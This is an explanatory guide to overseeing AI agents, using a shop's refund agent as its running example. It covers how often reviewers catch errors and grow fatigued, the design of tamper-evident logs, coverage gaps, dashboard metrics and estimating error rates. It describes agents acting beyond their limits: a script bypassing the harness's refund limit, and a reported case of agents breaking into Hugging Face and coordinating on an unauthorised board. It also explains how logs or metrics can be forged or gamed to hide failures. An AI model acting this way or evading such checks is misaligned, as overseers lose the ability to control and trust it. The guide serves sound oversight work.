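An overconfident agent makes reviews look less valuable than they are. If it states a confidence of 0.98 that a refund is correct, the implied chance of error is 2%. With reviewers who catch 60% of errors, a review appears to be worth 0.02 × 60 × 0.6 = 0.72 euros, less than the 2 euros it costs, so the rule lets the refund through. But if only 90% of such refunds are correct, a review is worth 3.60 euros and the rule should have flagged the refund. Over 1,000 refunds that can't be undone, the shop would expect to lose 1,200 euros but would actually lose 6,000. Reviewing them all would cost 2,000 euros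 and prevent 3,600 euros of losses. The rule should therefore use an error rate measured on the shop's own refunds, or a calibrated confidence value.

The 5-euro loss also depends on someone noticing the mistake while the refund can still be cancelled; otherwise, the loss is 60 euros. With perfect reviewers and a 5% error rate, reviewing these refunds is worthwhile if the shop notices fewer than about 36% of its mistakes in time.

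Reviewers also refuse actions that were correct, and the formula leaves out that cost. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, depending on what they saw. If the shop's reviewers wrongly refused 10% of correct refunds, and each refusal cost 5 euros in extra emails and goodwill, that would add nearly 50 cents to the average cost of a review. Some harms, such as sending one customer's address to another, have no sensible price. For those, a rule that always requires review is better than an invented value for L.

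### How people approve agents' requests

The formula is only as accurate as its value for r, and the published evidence on r is discouraging. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't accept everything.

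Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct. Partway through each coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The testers may also have cared less than they would at work, since none of their own files were at risk in the test environment.

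People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Going beyond the task was not always harmful, though, and 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

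Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. A shop that lets managers write the review rules should check how many of those rules are "allow" or "never" rather than "ask".

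Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
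| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from linking them could be due to chance. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Even the slowest screen took only 38.6 seconds, which costs about 32 cents at a wage of 30 euros an hour. The shop's calculation assumes 2 euros per review, which covers four minutes at that wage.

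People refused 13.6% of bad requests in Anthropic's test and 75.8% on the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' test. The tasks differed, and so did how often bad requests appeared. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People probably look harder when they keep finding problems. If one refund in twenty is wrong, the shop shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch three quarters of the errors.

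*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval screens in use show a raw command on a single line, as in the top row of the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some reports involving both.

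Shi and DiFranzo warned about a loss of attention that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or risky practice involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%), so warning reviewers about the dangers may not change much. Only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents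 did.

These are people's own accounts of their habits, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in records of 400 people's 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, but they couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved.

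### Signs of approval without reading

A log can show patterns that suggest careless approval, but each of them can have an innocent cause:

| Pattern in the log | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval two seconds after opening the request | The reviewer had just discussed the case with the customer | Phone and email records for the order |
| Eighty approvals in a row | The rule flags too many sound refunds | Errors found later among the eighty |
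| The reviewer never opened the complaint | The screen already quoted it in full | The stored version of the screen |
| Twenty approvals within one minute | The reviewer read all twenty, then clicked | When the reviewer opened each request |
| Approvals rise and comments fall over months | The agent has improved and earned trust | Error rate for each agent version |
| A standing "always allow" rule | The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage | Where the rule applies |

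The time between request and decision is a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer checked the request. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, probably because the requests spent longer in a queue. The approval record therefore needs the time when the reviewer opened the request, although a reviewer can leave a request open without reading it.

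Yu and colleagues suggest sending long runs of approvals by one person to a second reviewer, rotating reviewers, and showing reviewers their approval trend beside the defects found later. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. The shop's software should therefore not offer to stop requesting approval after eighty approvals. If the refunds are sound, it is better to change the rule that flags them. A system can also make fewer requests without giving up protection. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

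The shop can also measure r directly by placing known errors in the queue, such as a refund for an item the customer never bought. The harness has to mark these as tests in a field that reviewers can't see, and keep any that are approved from reaching the payment provider. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. The shop will need a good number of them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. That range is too wide to tell whether a 2-euro review of a 60-euro refund pays for itself.

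## Making the log complete and hard to alter

The reviewers' catch rate, like any figure taken from the log, is only as reliable as the records behind it. A refund may have no record. A record may be false, for instance if it lists 60 euros when the payment provider paid out 600. Or somebody may have altered a true record later, perhaps to add an approval that E-12 never gave. A safeguard against one of these faults does little against the other two, so the shop has to check separately for coverage (the share of real actions that appear in the log), accuracy and later changes.

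Published formats tend not to distinguish between a log's completeness, its protection against changes, and the truth of its entries. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual internet draft for a sealed archive of an agent's session, promises that anyone can verify that the archive accounts for every action, but later concedes that an agent in control of its own logging could invent a consistent record from the start. Ojewale and colleagues list coverage and protection against changes as separate properties of an audit trail, but they do not include the truth of each entry.

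### Where to record

A program could record the lamp refund at several points on its way to the payment provider. One is a gateway, a program that forwards requests from many agents and other software to outside services.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | its plan and stated reasons | whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| The harness | every call the model proposes, with holds, approvals and results | actions that bypass it, such as a request from a script the agent started |
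| A gateway | every request that passes through it, from any program | calls the harness blocked, edits to local files, the complaint behind a refund |
| The called system | what took effect, whoever asked for it | blocked calls, the session, the approval |

The harness is the best place for the shop's main log because it is the only point that has both the blocked calls and the approvals. The shop can then check this log against the payment provider's ledger. If the agent can also run scripts, the shop needs a gateway too, and should store the payment key only there so that a script cannot reach the provider by another route.

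The agent should not write the log, since its self-reports can be wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write each record and append it to a store the agent cannot modify. Sharif lets agents with weak or no cryptographic identity log their own actions, but asks them to declare this in the session's first record. For other agents, Sharif recommends a separate recorder that signs with its own key.

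Sharif adds that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true between the harness and the agent, but the shop owns both and could change the harness to hide a month of mistaken refunds. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) has the same limit. The platform that manages the agents signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own trail, but the platform could still leave something out.

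A separate recorder can also miss actions. Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unsolved. An attacker may steer the agent onto a channel that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The investigators relied on records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and of the messages and files the agents exchanged on an unauthorised board. Even with these records, the investigators could only say what the motive seemed to be.

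A complete log of tool calls can still miss how a fault arose. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 agent runs, such as the agent reusing an approval after the harness restored an earlier state, or a false instruction passing through the agent's memory. Their checks found 16.7% of the faults with a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% with records of everything that moved into and out of the agent's context and memory. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fuller records, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere. The shop could close part of the gap by recording each use of an approval and the source of any text the agent loads from memory.

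A failure to record an action has to raise an alarm, wherever the recording takes place. Msebenzi (2026), in "The evidence.\* Family", another individual internet draft, points out that a silently dropped record later looks the same as an action that never happened. Msebenzi allows the operator either to report the failure and let the agent continue, or to withhold the result so that the agent does not build on an unrecorded action.

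### A chain of three records

To make later changes visible, each record can hold a fingerprint of the one before it. In Sharif's format the link is

link(N) = SHA-256(canonical text of record N − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing fingerprints. Each record is written in one fixed format, called its canonical text, because reordering the same fields would change the fingerprint. Three records of the lamp refund could form the chain below, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

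| Record | Content | Link to the previous record | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E-12 approves 60.00 EUR | none | 3f1a |
| 2 | harness sends the refund, 60.00 EUR | 3f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | provider confirms R-9034, 60.00 EUR | 9c27 | e805 |

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 2 to 50.00. The fingerprint of record 2 becomes 41bd, but record 3 still holds 9c27, so a checking program reports a break at record 3. The shop can recover the old amount only from a copy. The break does not prove fraud, since a crash or damaged storage can also break a chain. Msebenzi therefore labels a record "invalid" if it fails a check against a known key and "unverifiable" if the checker could not fully test it. An altered amount can produce either result, depending on which check fails first, so someone has to investigate both.

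If someone instead deletes record 3, the last one, the check passes because record 2 still matches record 1 and no remaining record refers to record 3. The log then shows that the harness sent a refund but contains no confirmation from the provider.

A closing record helps because it holds the number of records in the session and a fingerprint computed from all the links. But whoever deletes record 3 can also delete the closing record, so the checking program must treat a session without one as a fault. The published drafts do not fully enforce this. Sharif recommends a closing record without requiring it, and says monitoring systems should check for sessions that lack one. Msebenzi's equivalent is optional, so a chain that has lost both its last record and its closing record would pass every listed check. Stone's archive contains a signed fingerprint of the whole session, but the draft's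 verification steps never recompute it from the entries, so a shortened log could pass those too. The shop can avoid the problem by sending the record count and the latest fingerprint to its accountant every evening.

Anyone who controls the program that writes the log can change a record and rebuild the chain so that every link still matches. If they change record 2, for example, they compute new links for record 3 and every later record, including the closing one. At Sharif's estimate of about 0.11 milliseconds per record, rebuilding a chain of 10,000 records takes roughly one second.

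A digital signature prevents this if the forger lacks the private key. The recorder signs each record with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Storage administrators should have no access to the private key. A signature doesn't help if the forger controls the recorder, because the recorder will sign the new chain too. The public key also has to come from outside the log. Stone's archive includes both the public key and the checking program, so a forger could replace them along with the records. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the archive authenticates the key, and also offers the checking program separately.

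An outside timestamp can expose tampering even by a forger who has the private key. A timestamping authority receives a fingerprint and signs it together with the time. If the shop sends its latest fingerprint every hour, a chain that someone rebuilds the following week will not match the old timestamps. A forger can still change entries made since the last timestamp without being detected.

The shop could also keep two signed chains for the same session, showing one to its auditor and the other to the customer's bank. Msebenzi warns that a reader with only one of them cannot detect this. Hood borrows a remedy from the public logs that browsers use to check website certificates. One proof shows that an entry is in the log, and another that the newer version contains the older one unchanged. An outside witness can countersign each version. Hood's log records the creation, suspension and retirement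 of agents, not their tool calls, but the shop could publish its latest fingerprint in a similar log. That would prove only that the fingerprint existed. Msebenzi forbids operators from describing such records as attested by a third party, because the public log contains nothing about the refund itself.

An auditor should check which fields the fingerprint covers before relying on any chain. Stone's fingerprint covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost of the action, but not the tool's inputs, its outputs or any error. Stone left these out so that a company can shorten an output without breaking the chain. But in the shop, somebody could change the refund in the inputs from 60 to 600 euros and the chain would still pass verification.

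A hash chain can show that someone altered a logged entry, but not that the recorder failed to log an action. If an agent made 1,000 refunds and the recorder logged only 970, the chain would still pass verification.

### Testing coverage against the payment provider

Finding the missing refunds takes a second source that the shop's recorder did not write. The payment provider's ledger is a good one, because each entry stands for money that moved:

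coverage = ledger refunds with a matching action record ÷ all ledger refunds

Suppose the provider paid 1,000 refunds in March, and the shop's log has confirmed records for 970 of them. Coverage is 97%. To get this figure, the shop should:

1. Have someone outside the team that runs the agent download the ledger directly from the provider.
2. Fix the start and end of the period in one time zone, and wait for late records to arrive.
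3. Match each ledger entry to an action record by refund number, then compare the amount and currency.
4. List what is left over on each side.

Comparing totals is not enough. The lamp refund produced five records, and Microsoft notes that a single action in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, can trigger several logged events. A log could also contain 1,000 confirmed refunds of which only 970 match the ledger. Checking the amounts in step 3 tests accuracy as well as coverage, since it would expose a record of 60 euros for a payment of 600.

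The shop then has to trace the 30 refunds that have no match. An invented but plausible result is:

| Refunds | What the shop found | How it found it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | employees paid them on the provider's website | the ledger shows employees' accounts | leave them out of the agent's figure |
| 9 | the provider paid, but its reply never arrived | the log has a "sent" record for the same order and amount | add a linked record with the refund number |
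| 4 | the harness restarted and lost records it had not yet saved | the times fall within the restart | save each record before sending the refund |
| 3 | a script that the agent ran used an old copy of the payment key | the agent's account appears in the ledger, but the harness has no record | cancel the key and investigate |

The agent therefore made 986 refunds. The log has a complete record for 970 of them (98.4%), at least a partial record for 979 (99.3%) and none for seven. The shop could separate out the 14 manual refunds only because the agent has its own account with the provider. If employees and the agent shared an account, those 14 would look like missing records.

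The last three refunds are the most serious, although they make up only 0.3% of the total. They bypassed the harness and so also the 50-euro limit, which means that all three could be for 200 euros without approval. Missing records are rarely a random sample, and an auditor who tested only the 970 logged refunds might find that the shop had kept its rule every time. The shop should therefore report the number and value of unmatched refunds next to any compliance figure.

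The shop can check emails against the mail server's log, and order notes against the order system's version history. Lookups change nothing, so they may leave no trace outside the harness unless the order system records who opened each order. Where no second source exists, someone can perform a known action and check that it appears in the log. This finds only the gaps that the test covers, but it has exposed some important ones.

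### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

On 4 July 2025, an employee of Pistachio, a security training company, was trying to trigger audit log entries to test a product. He noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, whether the log showed the access could depend on how the user worded the request. An employee could therefore have read a confidential file without leaving the usual record, on purpose or by accident.

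Pistachio reported the fault the same day. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities, and on 14 August it told Pistachio it had no plans to disclose the fault. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

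Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files that Copilot had used. Before the fix, Pistachio describes an empty log, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an entry without the file's name. In either case, an investigator could not have used the log to show which file the user had reached. Pistachio argues that the log of any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August is probably incomplete, but neither account measures how many organisations were affected. As far as either account shows, the fix did not restore the missing information, so an organisation that relies on its log for that period should look for a second source.

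A similar fault in Copilot Studio came back after Microsoft repaired it. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, reports that for at least four weeks in August and September 2025 the product did not log four kinds of administrative action, which concerned the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents. Someone might therefore have changed an agent's logging settings without leaving a record. Microsoft restored the entries by 5 October, but by March 2026 two of the four kinds were again appearing inconsistently. Datadog waited 24 hours after each test before searching the log, to avoid mistaking a delay for a gap. The shop should repeat its own coverage test regularly, and after every update to the harness, because a log that passes once can later develop gaps.

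Logs can also be incomplete without any software fault. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from a security training organisation, warns that one common feed of Microsoft 365 logs carries only about 40% of audit activity by default, with nothing in the data to show that the rest is missing. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces session records for Claude Code, but excludes sessions on the web and those that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company whose developers also use those routes would have a log of only some of their work. Switching the log on late leaves a permanent gap, because activity from before a customer enabled the service is never recorded, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ.

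### Storage and secrets

The records themselves take little space. At Shah and Kathrotia's figure of 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. If the shop handles 1,000 complaints a month with ten records each, it adds about 5 megabytes a month. Screenshots take much more space. An agent that operates programs by looking at the screen can produce hundreds of megabytes or more over a thousand steps, and nobody can take the same screenshot again later.

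Content is harder to handle, because a tool's arguments may contain passwords, card numbers and addresses. Stone requires the recorder to replace any input whose field name contains a word such as "password", "token" or "key". This rule is easy to apply and catches the obvious cases, but it would also blank out a field called "keyboard_model" and miss a card number that customer C-338 typed into the complaint. Also checking the values would catch more. The filter has to run before the recorder writes the record, because removing a secret from a chained field later breaks the chain.

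If the shop stored only a fingerprint of the agent's email, an investigator would lose most of the evidence in the text. Suppose customer C-338 claims that the email promised a new lamp as well as the refund. The shop can check a copy that C-338 forwards against the fingerprint, but a single changed space would make the check fail. If C-338 has deleted the message, the shop cannot tell what the agent wrote. An investigator also cannot search fingerprints for other customers who received the same promise, or for instructions hidden in a complaint. For a refund agent, the shop should keep the full complaint and email in their separate store, at least until disputes are unlikely.

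### Erasing data without losing the chain

In many cases, EU law gives customers the right to have the shop erase their personal data. If the shop deleted record 2 from the chain above, record 3 would no longer match the record before it. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a tombstone, a record that keeps the identifier, the time and the link, and includes the reason for the deletion.

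Because the tombstone has different content, it has a different fingerprint, and the link in record 3 would still fail. The tombstone therefore stores the old fingerprint, 9c27. A checking program finds the same value in record 3 and accepts the break. This proves that a record with that fingerprint was once there, but not what it contained. An employee who wanted to hide a bad refund could replace its record with a tombstone and give a customer's request as the reason. The shop should require a second person to approve each tombstone, link it to the customer's actual request, and count tombstones in every audit.

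It is better to need few edits to the chain. The shop keeps complaints and emails in a separate store, so it can erase their text without touching the chain. When customer C-338 asks for erasure, the shop deletes the email and the secret value mixed into its fingerprint, and the chain still matches. The customer number remains, and it may still count as personal data while the shop can connect it to a name. Sharif tells operators to identify personal data in their records even when it is hashed.

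Shah and Kathrotia want the source text kept for as long as an agent's memory contains anything derived from it, so that an investigator can trace the memory back to its source. If the agent has stored a note about C-338's complaint for future conversations, the shop should erase the note together with the complaint. The shop may not erase records that a law requires it to keep.

### Who may read, write and delete

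Action records and stored content need separate permissions. For example, Anthropic's audit log export for business customers contains chat identifiers but not chat titles or text. Only the highest-ranking administrators can export the titles and text. Anthropic's Compliance API also has separate permissions for reading and deleting content.

| Role in the shop | Action records | Complaints and emails | Other rights |
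|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | no access | only the current case | none |
| Harness | add only | add only | signs records |
| Dashboard user | read, without customer numbers | no access | none |
| Reviewer E-12 | read, for held refunds | read, for held refunds | none |
| Investigator | read | read, for a named case | none |
| Storage administrator | no changes | delete after approval | no signing key |

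Sharif recommends two copies of the log, one that staff can search and one that only accepts additions. A different party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, should run the second copy, and a program should compare the two hourly or daily. This protects the shop from an administrator who edits the searchable copy. A small shop could use a storage account that blocks deletion for a set period and give its accountant control of that account. The lock would also block legitimate erasure, which is another reason to keep personal text out of that copy.

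Opening a complaint or an email should also create a log entry, because employees could otherwise browse customers' messages unnoticed. A detailed log also has legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, explains that if records show an assistant opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if the assistant consulted them only briefly. The shop should therefore set a retention period for the complaints and emails before any dispute begins, and suspend deletion once one does.

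## Computing dashboard figures and alerts from the log

In October 2026, GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and managing code, announced a beta dashboard for AI agents (GitLab, 2026). Three tiles at the top show the number of active agents, their sessions and their tool calls over the last 7 or 30 days, each with the daily trend and the change from the previous period. Further down, the dashboard compares the agents in use with the approved ones and shows which projects have the most agent activity.

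### What activity counts can tell an overseer

Counts like these are useful for taking stock of agent use. A security team that approved two agents and sees five on the dashboard learns that at least three are unapproved, a total that no single session would show. A sudden rise in tool calls is also a reason to ask which team has started using a new tool.

The counts don't show whether the agents' work was correct or authorised. In the shop, the four tool calls for order 4817 would add four to the total, although only one of them moved money. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists eleven types of event behind the dashboard, which cover sessions, model requests and tool calls but not approvals. Nobody could compute from those events alone how many risky actions a person had approved.

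A low count may mean data is missing. According to *Audit AI events*, GitLab does not store agents' audit events until somebody switches storage on, and a company that runs its own gateway gets none until it configures the gateway to forward them. Agents on developers' own machines, such as Claude Code and Cursor, need a separate set-up. A zero can therefore mean that no agent ran or that agents ran but did not report. The shop's dashboard should show "no data" when agents did not report, with the time of the last record from each source.

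Counts per person can also be wrong. By default, GitLab records a service account as the author of an agent's events and puts the human user in a separate field. If the session runs on the user's own credentials, the user is the author. A program that groups events by author would therefore count much of the agents' activity under a single service account rather than under each developer.

While preparing the beta, GitLab's developers also found that some dashboard counts didn't match. GitLab's *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta* explains that the tiles counted only GitLab's own agents, while the lists of developers and projects ignored the filter and counted all agents. A project's sessions could therefore have exceeded the total on the tile. The first beta was limited to GitLab's own agents, with external ones to follow in the next release. Adding them will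 raise the totals even if nobody uses agents more, so a chart should mark the date of such a change.

### Five figures and how each can mislead

More useful figures compare two counts, or measure how long something took. The shop could compute these five:

| Figure | What to count or measure | Out of | How it can look better while oversight gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | the agent's refunds in the payment provider's ledger that have a matching action record | all the agent's refunds in the ledger | the matching program starts to accept any record with the same amount |
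| Review before execution | R3 and R4 actions that a person approved before they ran | all R3 and R4 actions that ran | somebody moves actions into a lower reversibility class |
| Override rate | reviews that ended in "modified" or "rejected" | all reviews that ended in a decision | reviewers stop reading and approve everything |
| Median review time | time from opening a request to deciding it | all decided requests | difficult requests expire and drop out |
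| Missing fields | records with at least one required field empty | all records | the harness fills every gap with "not_assessed" |

Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a month, all in class R4, and employees review 50 of them before they are sent, or 5%. Someone then decides that the shop can correct most emails with a follow-up, and moves all but 60 to R2. If the 50 reviewed emails are among those 60, the share of R4 emails reviewed before execution rises to 83%, even though employees review no more emails than before. The dashboard should therefore show the number of actions in each class and the version of the classification rules beside the percentage.

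Neither a rise nor a fall in the override rate is clearly good. A fall from 8% to 2% may mean that the agent has improved or that tired reviewers are missing errors. To find out which, a second employee can check a random sample of approved refunds. If the share of errors in that sample has risen, the reviewers are missing more of them.

Review time is just as ambiguous. If five requests take 20 seconds, 30 seconds, 40 seconds, 5 minutes and 9 minutes, the median is 40 seconds. If the two slowest expire without a decision instead, they drop out of the calculation, the median falls to 30 seconds and the team looks faster. A dashboard should therefore show the number of expired requests next to the median review time.

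The shop also has to decide which month an action belongs to. If the agent proposes a refund on 31 March and E-12 approves it on 1 April, both the refund and its review should count towards March. Otherwise April could have more reviews than refunds that needed review.

### Why reviewed refunds don't give the error rate

Managers usually want to know how often the agent is wrong, but none of the five figures measures this. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds over ten months. The shop's rules flag 400 of them, and employees review all 400 and find that 60 are wrong.

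Suppose an agent issues 10,000 refunds, rules pick out 400 that look doubtful, and reviewers find that 60 of those were wrong. The overall error rate can't yet be calculated from the log, because nobody has checked the other 9,600. Dividing 60 by 10,000 gives 0.6%, but only by treating every unreviewed refund as correct. The 15% from dividing 60 by 400 is the error rate among refunds chosen because they looked doubtful, so it may not apply to the rest.

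So the shop draws 200 of the other 9,600 at random, and an employee finds 4 errors among them. That is 2%, which suggests about 192 errors in the unflagged group. Adding the 60 known errors gives about 252 in 10,000, or 2.5%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four errors. The standard exact method, known as Clopper-Pearson, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.55% to 5.04% for the unflagged refunds:

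| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 9,600 unflagged refunds | 53 | 192 | 484 |
| Plus errors among the 400 flagged refunds | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 113 | 252 | 544 |
| Overall error rate | 1.1% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The high end is almost five times the low end. A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when errors are rare, and here it would put the upper limit for the unflagged refunds at 3.9% instead of 5.04%. If the employee checked 1,000 refunds and found 20 errors, the overall range would narrow to roughly 1.8% to 3.6%, but the checking would take five times as much work. Even a sample of 200 with no errors would be compatible with about 140 errors in the unflagged group.

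The random check also shows how well the flagging rules work. They caught 60 of an estimated 252 errors, or 24%, with an interval of 11% to 53%. A manager who saw only the count of 60 might have thought the rules worked better than they did.

A dashboard has to label which error rate it shows. If employees stopped 60 wrong refunds before payment, the agent was wrong in 2.5% of its proposals, but 1.9% of the refunds that the shop paid were wrong (about 192 of 9,940). Both rates are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the people checking recognise every error.

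### What the log must store for the estimate

The calculation gives each error a weight that depends on how likely somebody was to check that refund:

estimated errors = Σ 1 / π_i, added up over every refund that a check found to be wrong

Here π_i is the chance that refund i is checked. The shop checks every flagged refund, so π_i = 1 and each error counts once. An unflagged refund has a 200 in 9,600, or 1 in 48, chance of being checked, so each error found in that group counts 48 times. The estimated total is 60 × 1 + 4 × 48 = 252 errors.

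The log therefore needs the reason for each check and the chance of being selected, as in this invented record:

```json
{
  "action_id": "a7316",
  "selected_for": "random_check", "selection_rule_version": "3",
  "pool_size": 9600, "number_drawn": 200,
  "check_status": "completed", "check_result": "wrong"
}
```

If the log recorded only "reviewed: yes", an analyst would find 64 errors in 600 reviewed refunds and report an error rate of 10.7%, a third wrong answer. Nobody could correct the figure later without knowing which rules applied each day.

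The chance of selection matters more when it varies. The shop might check one in ten refunds above 30 euros and one in a hundred below. An error found in the sample then counts as 10 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. If the shop never checks refunds below 5 euros, their chance of selection is zero and the estimate doesn't cover them. An employee who skips the 20 most confusing cases in the sample will probably make the agent look better than it is, so the log's status field should show that those 20 checks are missing.

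### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

An alert prompts someone to review one action immediately. Its usefulness depends on how common the problem is, known as the base rate. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 refunds result from hidden instructions in a customer's message, and a detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate refunds.

| | Refunds | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
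| Manipulated | 20 | 19 |
| Honest | 9,980 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 219 |

Only 19 of the 219 alerts are real, or about 9%. In general,

share of alerts that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s the share of real cases the detector catches and f the share of harmless cases it flags. For half of the alerts to be real at this base rate, the detector could flag only 0.19% of honest refunds, about a tenth of its present rate. Base rates this low are realistic, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found irreversible commands almost as rarely in coding sessions.

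The shop can also raise the base rate by running the detector only on refunds that are more likely to be manipulated. Suppose 16 of the 20 manipulated refunds are among the 800 that came with an attachment. On those 800, the detector would raise about 31 alerts. About half of the alerts the employee checks would then be real, but the shop would catch 15 manipulated refunds instead of 19.

Whether 219 alerts are too many depends on what they cost. They come to about five a week over ten months and, at 2 euros each, cost 438 euros, or 23 euros for every manipulated refund found. That is worth spending to find refunds of 60 euros, provided the employee still reads the two hundredth alert carefully. In its June 2026 release notes, GitLab says that false positives from its scanner for leaked passwords and keys cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the results. GitLab was announcing a product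 to filter out these false positives, but the complaint is plausible. The log should record what each alert turned out to be, so that the shop can calculate its own share of false alarms.

### How well people find errors in a trace

An employee who opens an alert still has to find the fault in the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of this task using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

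In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its steps and screenshots. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. Another task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, six of them because the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed the estimate.

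The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But several participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

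For the third study, the researchers added such a list to the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
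| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

Confidence rose more than accuracy, and it rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer. Participants recognised errors faster with the new display, but the published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display.

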